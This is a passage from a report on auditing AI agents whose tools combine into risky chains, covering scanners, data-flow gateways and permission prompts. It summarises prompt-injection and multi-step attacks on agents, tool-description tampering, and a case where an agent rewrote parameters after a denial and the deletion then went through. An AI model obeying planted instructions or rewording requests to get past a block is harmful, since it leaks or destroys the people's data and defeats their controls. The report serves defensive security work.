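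If the account can read the salary figures, the outcome depends on whether the data owner has labeled the table with a transmission ban. If so, the runtime guards end the session, at the latest when the agent tries to post to Slack. If not, the guards let the post through, though a filter on outgoing messages might still detect the figures. If nothing detects them, the first person to catch the mistake may be an employee who reads them in Slack.

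### Who can catch which failure

The table compares five remedies. "Partly" means that the remedy works only under conditions described below.

| Remedy | Who does the work | Honest mistake | Self-serving label | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central floor | Central security team | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent labeling | Deployer's security team and data owners | Yes, if they can inspect the tool | Yes, if they can inspect the tool | Only when someone repeats it |
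| Pinned version | Deployer's platform team | No | No | Yes, for software the deployer runs |
| Signed description | Developer signs, host or gateway checks | No | No | Only if the signed text changes |
| Fresh review after updates | Tool's owner and whoever reviewed the combinations | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they learn of the update |

A central floor requiring Confidential for anything connected to the company's main database would have fixed the database tool's label, whether the developer chose that label by mistake or for convenience. The central team should attach the floor to something the developer doesn't control, such as the database account, because a developer could avoid a floor on "database tools" by calling the tool a report generator. A floor on sensitivity wouldn't catch the PDF converter, whose description was wrong about where the data went.

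Independent labeling is the strongest remedy for a wrong label, but it takes the most work. The security team can test what the tool does, and the data owner can decide how sensitive its data is. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner that could help by flagging risky abilities before deployment. But a scanner built for other security problems may miss a false description. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches, four such scanners flagged between 5 and 50, while Shi and colleagues' checker found 192. The comparison is biased toward their checker because they drew the test cases from its verdicts. Scanners also raise false alarms. Afsar cites a study in which people checked a sample of alerts from MCP scanners and confirmed fewer than half.

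The deployer can also enforce a limit that doesn't depend on the developer's label. Ma and colleagues built a system that gives each database server a ceiling on its access (reading, writing or administration) and blocks any query above it. In their demonstration, planted text led a reporting server with an administrator's account to issue a command to delete a table, and the ceiling blocked it. The checks added 28 millionths of a second to the average query and cut typical throughput by 13.6%. The server has to run on the same machine as the database. The ceiling also doesn't distinguish one table from another, so it would have allowed the salary query, which only reads data.

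Pinning would have protected anyone who had reviewed postmark-mcp 1.0.15 and stayed on it, but someone who first installed it two days later and pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious version. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone has to decide when to update the pinned version. Pinning doesn't work for servers that a vendor runs remotely. According to Afsar's count, these made up almost half of the official registry by August 2026.

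A signature on a tool's description shows who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. A deployer that required Postmark's own signature would have rejected the copy. But a signature doesn't show that the description is true, because a developer can also sign an inaccurate one.

A fresh review after each update complements pinning, because the reviewer can compare the two versions before the deployer moves the pin. The review may also reveal an old mistake. For registry descriptions, Bharti recommends an automatic check whenever the text changes, plus a regular sweep of everything. Reviewing only the servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Reviewers also need to confirm that they have the current version. In Bharti's own scanner, 747 verdicts referred to descriptions no longer in the registry,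 and about half of those verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner was reading old copies.

A deployer often depends on the vendor to announce updates to a remote server. MCP lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but the notice doesn't cover changes to the tools' code. Repeating a few test calls might reveal a difference, but it would have missed postmark-mcp's blind copies unless the tester also checked the mail service's records. A deployer that can't inspect a remote tool should probably assume that anything the tool receives could leave the company, and label the tool accordingly.

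## Whether combined tools can be audited

Even if every tool has an accurate policy, someone has to check what the tools can do together. An auditor can look for combinations that could cause harm before deployment, but only records of use can show which sequences of tools an agent actually ran, and with what data.

### The hours a manual review would take

Suppose an agent has 32 tools, the number in Schneider and colleagues' test catalog, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each possible set of tools, ignoring the order of calls.

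| Tools in each set | Number of sets | Hours of review | Extra hours for a 33rd tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 496 | 83 | 5 |
| Three | 4,960 | 827 | 83 |
| Four | 35,960 | 5,993 | 827 |

Checking every set of three tools would take one person about five months. Keeping up with changes may be the bigger problem. A company that adds one tool a month would need at least 83 hours each month to check the new sets, about half of one person's working time. In the ten minutes allowed for each set, a reviewer can read the three descriptions and think about them, but has little time to run the tools.

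Reviewing only pairs of tools would take two weeks, which many companies could manage. But when Zha and colleagues used software to search public MCP servers for risky chains, only 40.5% of the chains it reported had two tools. Another 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four, the longest the search allowed. A reviewer who stopped at pairs might spot some longer chains but would easily miss others.

### Searching for chains automatically

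Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe software that cuts this work down by starting from the possible harm:

1. It reads the tools' source code to find those whose input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command.
2. It works backward to other tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a file or database.
3. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need.
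4. The software writes a request that should lead the agent through the sequence, and revises it until the agent complies five times in a row.
5. It tests whether harmful input really reaches the dangerous operation.

ChainFuzzer tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. It confirmed vulnerabilities in 19 of them, and these are the 365 that Schneider and colleagues cite. Of the 365, 83% needed more than one tool. With the step that links tools switched off, ChainFuzzer found only 63.

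ChainFuzzer took 3.4 hours on average to search each application. The applications had about 50 tools each, enough for 19,600 sets of three, but ChainFuzzer narrowed the search to about 119 candidate sequences per application. The researchers checked 200 of these sequences by hand and found that 183 were correct at every step.

The 83% applies only to the five kinds of flaw ChainFuzzer looks for, which include running an attacker's code and tampering with a database query. Sending a confidential document to an outside address isn't one of them, so an agent with the file reader and the web client could pass. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 involved a malicious user giving the agent instructions. The other 140 involved harmful content from outside, such as a web page, and probably matter more for an agent that only trusted employees can use.

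Zha and colleagues' software, SCAN-MCP, covers far more tools but confirms much less. Language models summarize each tool's code and judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules then discard chains of tools that don't lead from untrusted input to a potentially damaging operation. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 possible flaws across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and 8,422 of those reports concerned chains.

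On an isolated machine, the researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers. They reproduced 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. When they ran only the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains, the harm did not occur, which is good evidence that those flaws depended on the combination. But 20 reports is a small sample, and none came from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 31% of all chain reports.

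Three existing scanners reported no chains on the same 100 servers. SCAN-MCP reported 20 with its filters on, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them. With the filters off, it reported 96, and they confirmed 27. An auditor would have to check 76 more reports to find the eight chains that SCAN-MCP missed with its filters on.

Most of the expense is in checking the reports, not in computer time. On a server with 22 tools, judging one ordered pair took less than half a second and cost about $0.0004. At that rate, all 992 ordered pairs among 32 tools would take about seven minutes and cost 41 cents.

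For an agent that combines several vendors' tools, SCAN-MCP's most important limitation is that it only looks for chains within one server. If the file reader comes from one vendor's server and the web client from another's, SCAN-MCP never compares them. There is less evidence about chains that cross between systems. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal analysis of connected agent protocols in which 30 of 35 failures appeared only in combination, but that analysis examined specifications, not running tools.

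One of the confirmed chains involved a widely used server that lets agents control a web browser. Together, its tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files could send a file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The vendor first told Zha and colleagues that this was outside its security scope, but fixed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later.

### Most flagged pairs are false alarms

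A skill is a package of instructions, reference files and scripts that gives an agent new abilities. Skills raise the same problem as tools because an agent can use several in one session. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their software, SkillReact, labeled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, then checked for ten forbidden combinations.

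Of the 1,520 skills, 651 had no forbidden combination on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them (22%) because the two skills together had at least one forbidden combination.

Most of the alarms were false. A person audited 200 of them with the help of two language models. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18% of alarms were real risks (95% confidence interval: 11% to 27%). The most common alarm, for file reading combined with outbound network access, was valid in only 2 of 20 cases. One reason for the false alarms is that SkillReact assigned labels by matching patterns in code and text, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could trigger an alarm.

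Suppose a company gives an agent 20 skills that resemble those in the registry, each of which has passed a check on its own. They form 190 pairs, of which SkillReact would flag about 42. By the researchers' estimate for pairs, about eight of those would be real risks. At ten minutes each, one person could review all 42 in a day. The figure of eight is rough, partly because the estimate assumes that when one pair sets off several alarms, they are either all valid or all false.

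The audit had a weakness that companies could easily repeat. One person reviewed all 200 cases after seeing both models' verdicts, and never overturned a verdict in the 159 cases where the models agreed. The models may have been right in all 159, or the auditor may have deferred to them. A company that uses language models to sort alarms should probably have its reviewer record a judgment before seeing the models' verdicts.

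A flagged pair doesn't cause harm by itself, either. The researchers asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a flagged pair, so the pair did not make them more willing. But the models could only answer in text, so the experiment couldn't measure what a pair adds when an agent can act.

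In another experiment, three Claude models did have tools, and each received the same request nine times. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. So if a company switches models, its earlier tests of a combination of tools may no longer apply.

### Scanners that examine one skill at a time

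Liu and colleagues tested how well ordinary scanners protect against risky combinations of skills. They gave agents ClawHub skills suited to 76 jobs in fields such as finance and health care. Each skill had passed the platform's safety checks. The researchers then planted instructions meant to lead the agent through a harmful sequence of skills, such as reading private data, packaging it as a report and sending it out.

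In the experiment on scanners, agents completed such a sequence in 63.2% of tests when there was no scanner. Removing every skill that a scanner flagged lowered this to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on which of the three scanners was used.

The researchers describe this protection as limited, which is fair if a company relies on scanners alone. But the scanners never examine combinations, so preventing up to half of the sequences is a useful result. They presumably did this by removing a skill that each sequence needed.

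The choice of model again made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed the sequence in 26% of tests on one agent platform and 13% on another, compared with 64% and 48% for DeepSeek-V4. Some completed sequences did no harm because the last step didn't have its intended effect.

The experiments may also help an auditor decide which sets of skills to check first. With DeepSeek-V4, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on average with two skills, 55% with three, 38% with four and 22% with six. Liu and colleagues think that one intermediate step makes the sequence look like routine work, while further steps give the agent more chances to fail. If other models behave similarly, it makes sense to check sets of three before sets of four, which would also take seven times as long to review.

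### Harm spread over several requests

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an early study of harmful chains, examines attacks in which every step except the last looks harmless. In one example, an agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all compressed files to save space. Each request sounds like housekeeping, but together they destroy the document. A reviewer could hardly forbid this combination, because people need to compress and delete files.

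The researchers tested 483 such cases on eight models, including GPT-4.1, and the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew exactly which tools and data the agent had. The researchers also wrote the harmless early steps into the conversation's history instead of having each model carry them out. In a smaller test with real MCP servers, the attacker at first knew only how to call the tools. Attacks on 32 tasks succeeded 35.5% of the time with a prepared chain and 12.5% of the time when the attacker improvised.

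All of those models are now old. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six others, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Its attacks differed from the earlier ones. A simulated customer tried to talk a shop's agent into breaking an explicit rule, for example by claiming that another employee had already approved the request.

Failure rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral-Large-3. Failures included both broken rules and cases where the agent resisted but then didn't reach the correct outcome, such as a permitted alternative the customer had accepted. In another set of tests, where the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation, the average failure rate was 17 percentage points higher, at 56%. An auditor who starts every test in a fresh session may therefore underestimate how often agents fail in longer ones.

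### What a search before deployment leaves open

ChainFuzzer and SCAN-MCP both need source code, so neither can search a remote server whose vendor keeps the code private. Even with public code, SCAN-MCP could not reliably match 10.7% of the tools it found to the code that runs them.

A company would also have to repeat the search whenever it adds a tool or a vendor updates one. This is practical where the code is available, because the search needs little computing power.

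Other risks don't appear in a list of capabilities. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk comes from the path an agent takes between skills, which depends on its task and the state of the session. One skill can also influence the use of another without passing it data. For example, a skill might check a script and report no problems, and the agent might treat that advice as permission to run the script with another skill. A search for data passing between the two skills could miss the connection.

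Nor would a search of the tools' code have caught the invoice agent that tried to renew a contract.

The security team, the data's owner and the business owner may therefore all have to judge what an automated search reports. Sorting the 42 flagged pairs might take a day, but judging the few that remain could take much longer if these people work in different departments.

### The records needed to reconstruct a chain

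After an incident, an investigator must find out what the agent did and where the data went. OpenAI's guide lists the minimum records to collect. The table applies that list to an agent that runs on one vendor's platform, reads a contract from a second vendor's document store and sends the text to a third vendor's grammar service.

| Record on OpenAI's list | What it should show in this case | Where the trail can break |
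|---|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it, and the task | An employee asked the agent to polish the contract | The document store may log only a shared account |
| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimized or redacted | The employee's request and the rules that applied | The platform vendor may hold the conversation |
| Tool action and destination | One call to the document store and one to the grammar service | The deployer's gateway records only calls that pass through it |
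| Required approvals and enforcement decisions | Who or what allowed the second call | The approval may exist only in the platform vendor's logs |
| Result and material effect | The grammar service received the full text | Only the service's own records can show whether it kept the text or passed it on |
| Links to other security records | The same events in the company's network and login logs | Each company may identify the session differently |

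No single log contains everything an auditor needs. According to OpenAI, a gateway's log can show which action the agent attempted and with what authority. Logs from the machine show the agent's state at that moment. The host's logs can often help explain why the agent acted and which credentials it used. When a provider runs the agent, the deployer may have only the gateway's log, and not even that if the provider's platform calls the tools directly.

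The hardest part may be proving that the text in the second call came from the first. An investigator could compare the two texts if the gateway stored both. But OpenAI advises companies to minimize the sensitive content they keep, and an archive of everything agents have read would attract attackers. The gateway could store a fingerprint instead, a short code computed from the text. An ordinary fingerprint stops matching if the model changes even one word, though, and here the agent's task was to reword the text.

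Wu and colleagues propose that tools pass each other structured outputs, with labels showing which tool produced them and whether the content came from the user or from outside. The labels could survive rewriting, but only if the host and every vendor's tool kept them attached.

A chain can also span several sessions. If one agent writes salary figures to a task list on Monday and another posts the list on Tuesday, the logs show two ordinary pieces of work. An investigator can connect them only if both records identify the list and its version.

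OpenAI's minimum list doesn't explicitly include the version of each tool or the other tools the agent could have called. An investigator who doesn't have the versions can't tell whether a recent update caused the problem. If the record also omits the tools the agent didn't call, the investigator can reconstruct the chain but not the full combination of tools available to the agent, and so may not recognize other agents with the same weakness. A deployer could find many of these gaps before an incident by choosing a harmless session from the previous week and asking each vendor for its part of the record.

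Records can also shorten the next review. Suppose the logs show that an agent with 32 tools has used only 12 of them in six months. Removing the other 20 would reduce the sets of three tools to review from 4,960 to 220, and the review time from 827 hours to 37. Any unused tools left in place still need review, because an attacker may well use a tool that ordinary work doesn't need.

It is unclear how well people can recognize a harmful chain in the records. Li and colleagues did not test whether inspecting audit logs would reveal their attacks, and knew of no earlier study of similar attacks that had. In their closest test, they instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call. This lowered the attacker's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but two more attempts raised it to 86.7%. The instruction therefore did little against an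 attacker who kept trying.

### Who should do the audit

None of these studies compared kinds of auditor, so the choice of auditor has to be based on what auditors of each kind can usually access, how independent they are and what they know.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the agent | The agent's settings, its test environment and often the code of in-house tools | Low, because the team wants the agent in use | Knows the work well but may have little experience of attacks |
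| Central security team | Gateway records, tool policies and data rules | Moderate, because it may have written some of the rules it is checking | Can test attacks but may not recognize a business commitment |
| Internal audit | Usually any record inside the company | High, if it reports to the board | Good at checking whether people followed procedures, but may need technical help |
| Outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | High with respect to the builders, though the company pays it | Can specialize in agents but has to learn how the company works |

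None of the four normally has access to a vendor's code. An outside firm may have the best chance of getting it, because a vendor that refuses to show its code to customers might still show it to the firm in confidence. One firm could in principle examine two vendors' tools together if both vendors agreed.

Some of this work also has to be done more often than the rest. The team that builds the agent is best placed to run an automated search after every change, because it knows about the change first. The central security team could then try to reproduce the serious findings. Internal audit could pick a few sessions a year and check whether they can be reconstructed from the records. An outside firm is expensive, so it makes most sense for agents that could do a lot of damage, such as those that move money.

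Whoever checks the building team's work should look at the alarms the team dismissed. If about four in five alarms are false, a team that dismisses 34 of 42 pairs may have done its job properly, but a team that dismisses all 42 to meet a deadline would leave a similar record. Rechecking ten of the dismissed pairs would take less than two hours and might show which of the two happened.

Certification under a standard for AI agents, such as AIUC-1, could spare deployers some of this work. But tests under any standard can cover only the tools that the testers connected. Suppose a vendor obtains a certificate for an agent with five tools, and a customer adds a document store and a web client. The five tools form 10 pairs and the seven form 21, so the certificate does not cover 11 of the pairs the customer will use. Before relying on a certificate, a deployer should ask which tools and which model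 the testers used, whether they tried the tools together in one session, and which changes would require a new test.

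## Whether automatic rules can replace review, and who decides when they block work

A company that can't review every combination of tools could instead restrict where its data can go. If software keeps a salary table inside the company whichever tools handle it, nobody has to approve a file reader and a web client as a pair. ChainCaps and AGATE, two research systems published in 2026, work roughly this way. People still have to describe the tools, label the data and decide what happens when the software blocks legitimate work.

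### Permissions that travel with the data

ChainCaps is a small program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. A destination can be as narrow as one folder. Jiang and colleagues, who presented ChainCaps at a machine learning workshop in 2026, describe three steps:

1. Data that enters from a source, such as a file or a database, gets the budget the company has set for that source.
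2. When a tool combines or rewrites data, the result keeps only the destinations that all the inputs share and that the tool's own limit includes.
3. Before a tool sends, saves or runs anything, ChainCaps works out which data contributed to the request. The call goes through only if all of their budgets include the destination.

Suppose an agent summarizes a salary table together with pay benchmarks from a public website.

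| Data or tool | Show to the user | Save in the HR folder | Save in a shared task list | Email outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary table | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarizing tool's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resulting summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into y, then y's budget is B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ), where Pass(t) is the tool's limit. An intersection contains only what all its parts share. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that no chain of calls can regain a permission that one of its sources never had, unless someone grants an exception.

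Budgets can express more than the Compositor's four levels. Taint mode let salary figures into a widely readable task list because the list was inside the company. A budget can allow the HR folder but forbid the list.

The model's context is difficult to handle because ChainCaps can't trace which earlier text the model used to write a request. It therefore also keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows that budget with everything the agent reads. After reading the salary table, the agent can't email the public benchmarks either.

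Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with five models and three runs of each task. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. Many of the remaining failures involved scripts or chains of shell commands, where ChainCaps can't track how data moves.

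The harmless tasks may have been fairly easy. In a harder set, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of tasks, or 20% when it reset the context's budget at the start of each task. This reset is presumably safe only if the agent's earlier text is also removed.

The results also depend on the manifests, the files that describe each source and tool. Naive manifests stopped far fewer attacks than expert ones and let agents finish only half of the harmless tasks. Manifests written with a checklist did much better, blocking 90.9% of attacks without stopping any harmless task. Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to trusted manifests, because a malicious server that hides what it does can defeat the scheme.

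### Tracking who authorized an action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on authorization. In its opening example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. The value is the server's password, and whoever controls that address can read it. Permission to read the file and permission to update the record do not together give the agent permission to publish the password.

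AGATE accepts authorization only from the operator's settings or from an approval the host application has recorded. If a document claims that the user has approved all future refunds, AGATE does not treat the claim as authorization. AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of short stretches of the text an agent reads, then checking for the same stretches in anything the agent tries to send or save across a protected boundary.

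Twelve of the test scenarios involved simulated business tools, such as one for refunds. On a platform where AGATE could only record calls, agents made the targeted call at least once in all 12. On a platform where AGATE could block calls, agents made the targeted call in two, and one of those was a legitimate message to the right person. This is weak evidence of protection, because only the agents on the record-only platform received an instruction carrying the scenario's content. The tests also don't give an overall rate of attacks stopped.

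In the other case, AGATE denied a request that led toward permanently deleting mail. The agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the deletion tool went through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting and translation can defeat their matching.

The matching also interferes with ordinary work. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one denial. Five of the eight denials occurred because the job legitimately reused text the agent had read, and two because file names happened to match. The researchers didn't measure how many jobs failed as a result.

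The two systems therefore make different mistakes. ChainCaps restricts everything an agent writes after it reads something sensitive, so rewording doesn't help an attacker, but it also restricts unrelated work. AGATE restricts recognizable copies, which leaves unrelated text alone but misses paraphrases. Neither would necessarily stop the invoice agent from renewing a contract, because ChainCaps checks where data goes, and AGATE would allow the payment if the operator had authorized payments of that size to that vendor.

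### The work that remains

| Job | In ChainCaps | In AGATE | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the tools | A manifest for each tool | A list of permitted tools and the fields that carry data | Tool developers, with a check by the central security team |
| Label the data | A budget for each source | Protected files and trusted destinations | Data owners |
| Run the gateway | Route every relevant call through it | Maintain a connection to each host | Platform team |
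| Grant exceptions | Issue a signed, single-use token | Approve a request through the host or the operator | Depends on the data and the task |

This is still much less work than reviewing combinations. A 33rd tool needs one new manifest, while checking it by hand in every set of three tools would take about 83 hours. But the work never ends, because tools and data keep changing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which are safe but need new settings for each new capability.

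A tool without a manifest also needs a default. ChainCaps searches the names and descriptions of such tools for words suggesting that they can send, save or run things, and blocks what it can't account for. In Jiang and colleagues' collection of tools, the search found every tool that could do these things but also flagged many that couldn't. Some harmless new tools therefore wouldn't work for employees until somebody wrote a manifest.

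AGATE could block calls on one of its test platforms but only record them on another. When a platform team running the gateway reports that AGATE is installed, it should also say whether AGATE can block calls there or only record them.

### What strictness costs

The Compositor applies one merged policy to a whole session, which is simpler than tracking each value but rules out many combinations. In Schneider and colleagues' catalog, clearance mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of sets of three. Taint mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of sets of three.

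These are shares of all possible combinations, including many that nobody would request, so they don't measure how much work a company would lose. Schneider and colleagues also note that the rates depend on how a catalog spreads its policies across the four levels. If a company had 12 internal-only policies at the Internal level and four outbound ones at Public, clearance mode would allow 72 of the 120 pairs and block only 40%.

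Larger sets of policies are harder to satisfy. In the test catalog, clearance mode could allow at most 16 of the 1,820 possible sets of four policies. But tools that share a policy always pass together, which helps an agent whose tools are mostly of one kind.

### A coding agent with three tools

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a program to a new version of a library, a package of code the program relies on. The agent needs three tools from the catalog: WebFetch to read the library's upgrade notes online, Read to open the program's files, and Bash to run system commands, including the program's tests.

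| Tool | Level | Direction of data | Transmission ban | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFetch | Public | Outbound | No | 48 hours |
| Read | Confidential | Internal only | No | 48 hours |
| Bash | Restricted | Internal only | Yes | 4 hours |

Clearance mode rejects any combination of Read, Bash and WebFetch because no two have the same level. Taint mode allows Read and Bash together for four hours but rejects WebFetch with either of them. Relaxing one rule wouldn't allow all three, because Bash's ban, the rule against outbound tools in sessions at Confidential or above, and WebFetch's boundary protection would each block the request.

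Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long workflows into smaller chains, each with its own check. In taint mode, the programmer would need at least two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the upgrade notes but can't save them, because the catalog's file-writing tools are Confidential and can't run alongside an outbound tool. So the programmer has to carry the notes into the second session, where the agent edits the code and runs the tests.

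If a test then fails with an unfamiliar error, the agent can't look it up. The programmer has to take the error message to a new web session and decide whether it reveals anything confidential. The Compositor can account for the level of this starting material, but it defaults to Public if nobody supplies a level. A job with five such errors needs five decisions, so splitting the job brings back some of the human review that the software was meant to replace.

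Clearance mode would also put Read and Bash in separate sessions. But the agent would probably read and edit the files with Bash commands, so the separation would be rather pointless.

The split also has two security weaknesses. First, the upgrade notes might contain an injected instruction, and the session that receives them can run commands. The Compositor's levels record how secret data is, but not whether it came from an untrusted source. Second, Bash isn't "internal only" unless someone has cut off its internet access, because an ordinary shell command can post a file to a website.

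*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the splitting. Its agent can open a temporary branch to read an untrusted page. The branch can return answers in a form fixed in advance, such as a number or a choice from a list, and the software then discards the rest. When the software blocks a request, it lists steps that could make the request acceptable.

On 20 simulated office jobs, each repeated several times, an agent with the full system completed 88% of its runs. Without the temporary branches it completed 56.5%, and without the suggested steps 35%. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. Much of the work lost to strict rules may therefore be recoverable if the software offers the agent another way to continue after a block. But this wouldn't fully solve the programmer's problem, because upgrade notes are free text and can't be returned in a fixed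 form.

### Who may grant an exception

A sensible rule will sometimes block a legitimate task, such as a finance team sending confidential figures to its outside auditor. The systems differ in who could grant an exception and how much else that exception would allow.

| System | Who can grant the exception | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compositor | The owner of the blocking policy | Every later session that uses the tool |
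| ChainCaps | Whoever can issue signed tokens | One request, with data from the same sources |
| AGATE | The user through the host, or the operator | The exact request, by default up to three times in 30 minutes |
| APPA | A person, a fixed rule or a model, within preset limits | One exact call |

Changing a policy is a poor way to grant an exception, because the looser rule stays in force and applies to every team's agents. A single-use exception can cover just one file and one recipient, so sending next quarter's figures would need a new exception.

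The person whose task is blocked should be able to request an exception, since nobody else may know about the block. When no one is present to approve a request, AGATE denies it and keeps it for the operator. An agent running overnight might therefore wait until morning, which is a reason to name a deputy for urgent work.

The owner of the data is usually the best person to decide whether it may leave. For example, someone in finance knows whether an auditor is entitled to the figures, while the security team can judge whether the route is safe. Requesters shouldn't normally approve their own requests. Sierra lets its employees do this, but its gateway logs each case. A company could reasonably limit self-approval to less sensitive data. AGATE can exclude approvals by users altogether.

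APPA's preset limits would let a central team delegate these decisions without giving up control. For example, the team could let a department manager send Internal data to known partners, but never Restricted data to anyone. A manager who made a mistake or was fooled by an attacker couldn't exceed that limit.

How much each exception permits matters, as well as how long it lasts. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider an email from an untrusted source that lists ten tasks. A person can approve each action separately or endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten. Endorsing the email is less tiring, but if the person misses an eleventh instruction hidden in it, the agent may carry that out too. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends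 heavily on the situation.

Someone other than the person who granted the exceptions should review them later. Internal audit could do this each month by reading a sample and counting repeats. If finance has needed the same exception every week, the policy is probably too coarse and its owner should revise it. None of these papers reports how real company approvers used such exceptions, so the division of duties suggested here is a judgment.

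### Whether blocked work is recoverable

Schneider and colleagues defend strict rules on the grounds that people can notice a wrongly blocked task and correct the policy, but nobody can undo a leak. This argument is fair when comparing one wrong block with one leak, but less convincing when blocks are frequent, because people may start approving requests without thinking or find a way around the checks.

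The Compositor refuses outright, so it doesn't tire anyone with prompts. That problem arises when a company lets people override refusals. In the largest experiment on this, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

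An automatic check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells the product and wants agents to run longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Even so, the gap is large enough that asking a person about every command looks like a weak safeguard.

Developers' own accounts fit this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

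Letting people set their own rules in advance may not help much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent later asked to do things outside its task, they approved 66.8% of the requests, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and decided on each action individually. A company that lets each employee write exceptions could end up with the same prompts and less careful answers.

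Better prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested actions that are harmful only because of earlier steps, and others that are plainly forbidden. In one case, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

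Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Those given an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% when the prompt showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when it also stated the combined effect, such as that the file contained raw invoice rows. The difference between those last two rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the prompt that stated the combined effect and 16 seconds with the ordinary one.

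Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. An approver at work might see one unsafe request in hundreds. Spending 33 seconds on each request is practical for ten exceptions a day but not for several hundred, so the software has to decide most cases without human review.

People also avoid checks altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

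These figures concern people who switch off a tool's checks, not people who move to a tool the company hasn't approved, but the motive could easily be similar. If the gateway wrongly blocks an employee from summarizing a contract, they might paste it into a personal chatbot account. The company's records would show a successful block even though the contract had left the company. The block would have caused the leak it was meant to prevent, and the company couldn't correct the policy because no one had complained about it.

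Blocked work can therefore be recovered only if employees report the block and get an answer before they look for another route. A company can check this by following up on a sample of refused requests and asking whether the employee got an exception, found a safer method, gave up or finished the job elsewhere. It should also find out who can turn the checks off. Claude Code's automatic mode is meant to block some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, with no way to approve them, but a user can leave that mode or run the command personally.

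## Whether responsibility can be fixed between companies

Inside a company, a manager can end an argument between two teams by deciding which one is responsible. Nobody can do that for two vendors that have no contract with each other and may not know that a customer has connected their tools. A contract, a standard or a law has to assign their duties beforehand.

### How cloud companies divide the work

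Cloud computing raised an earlier version of this problem, and providers answered it with the shared responsibility model, a table that lists the parts of a system and which company secures each one. The division depends on how much of the system the customer rents.

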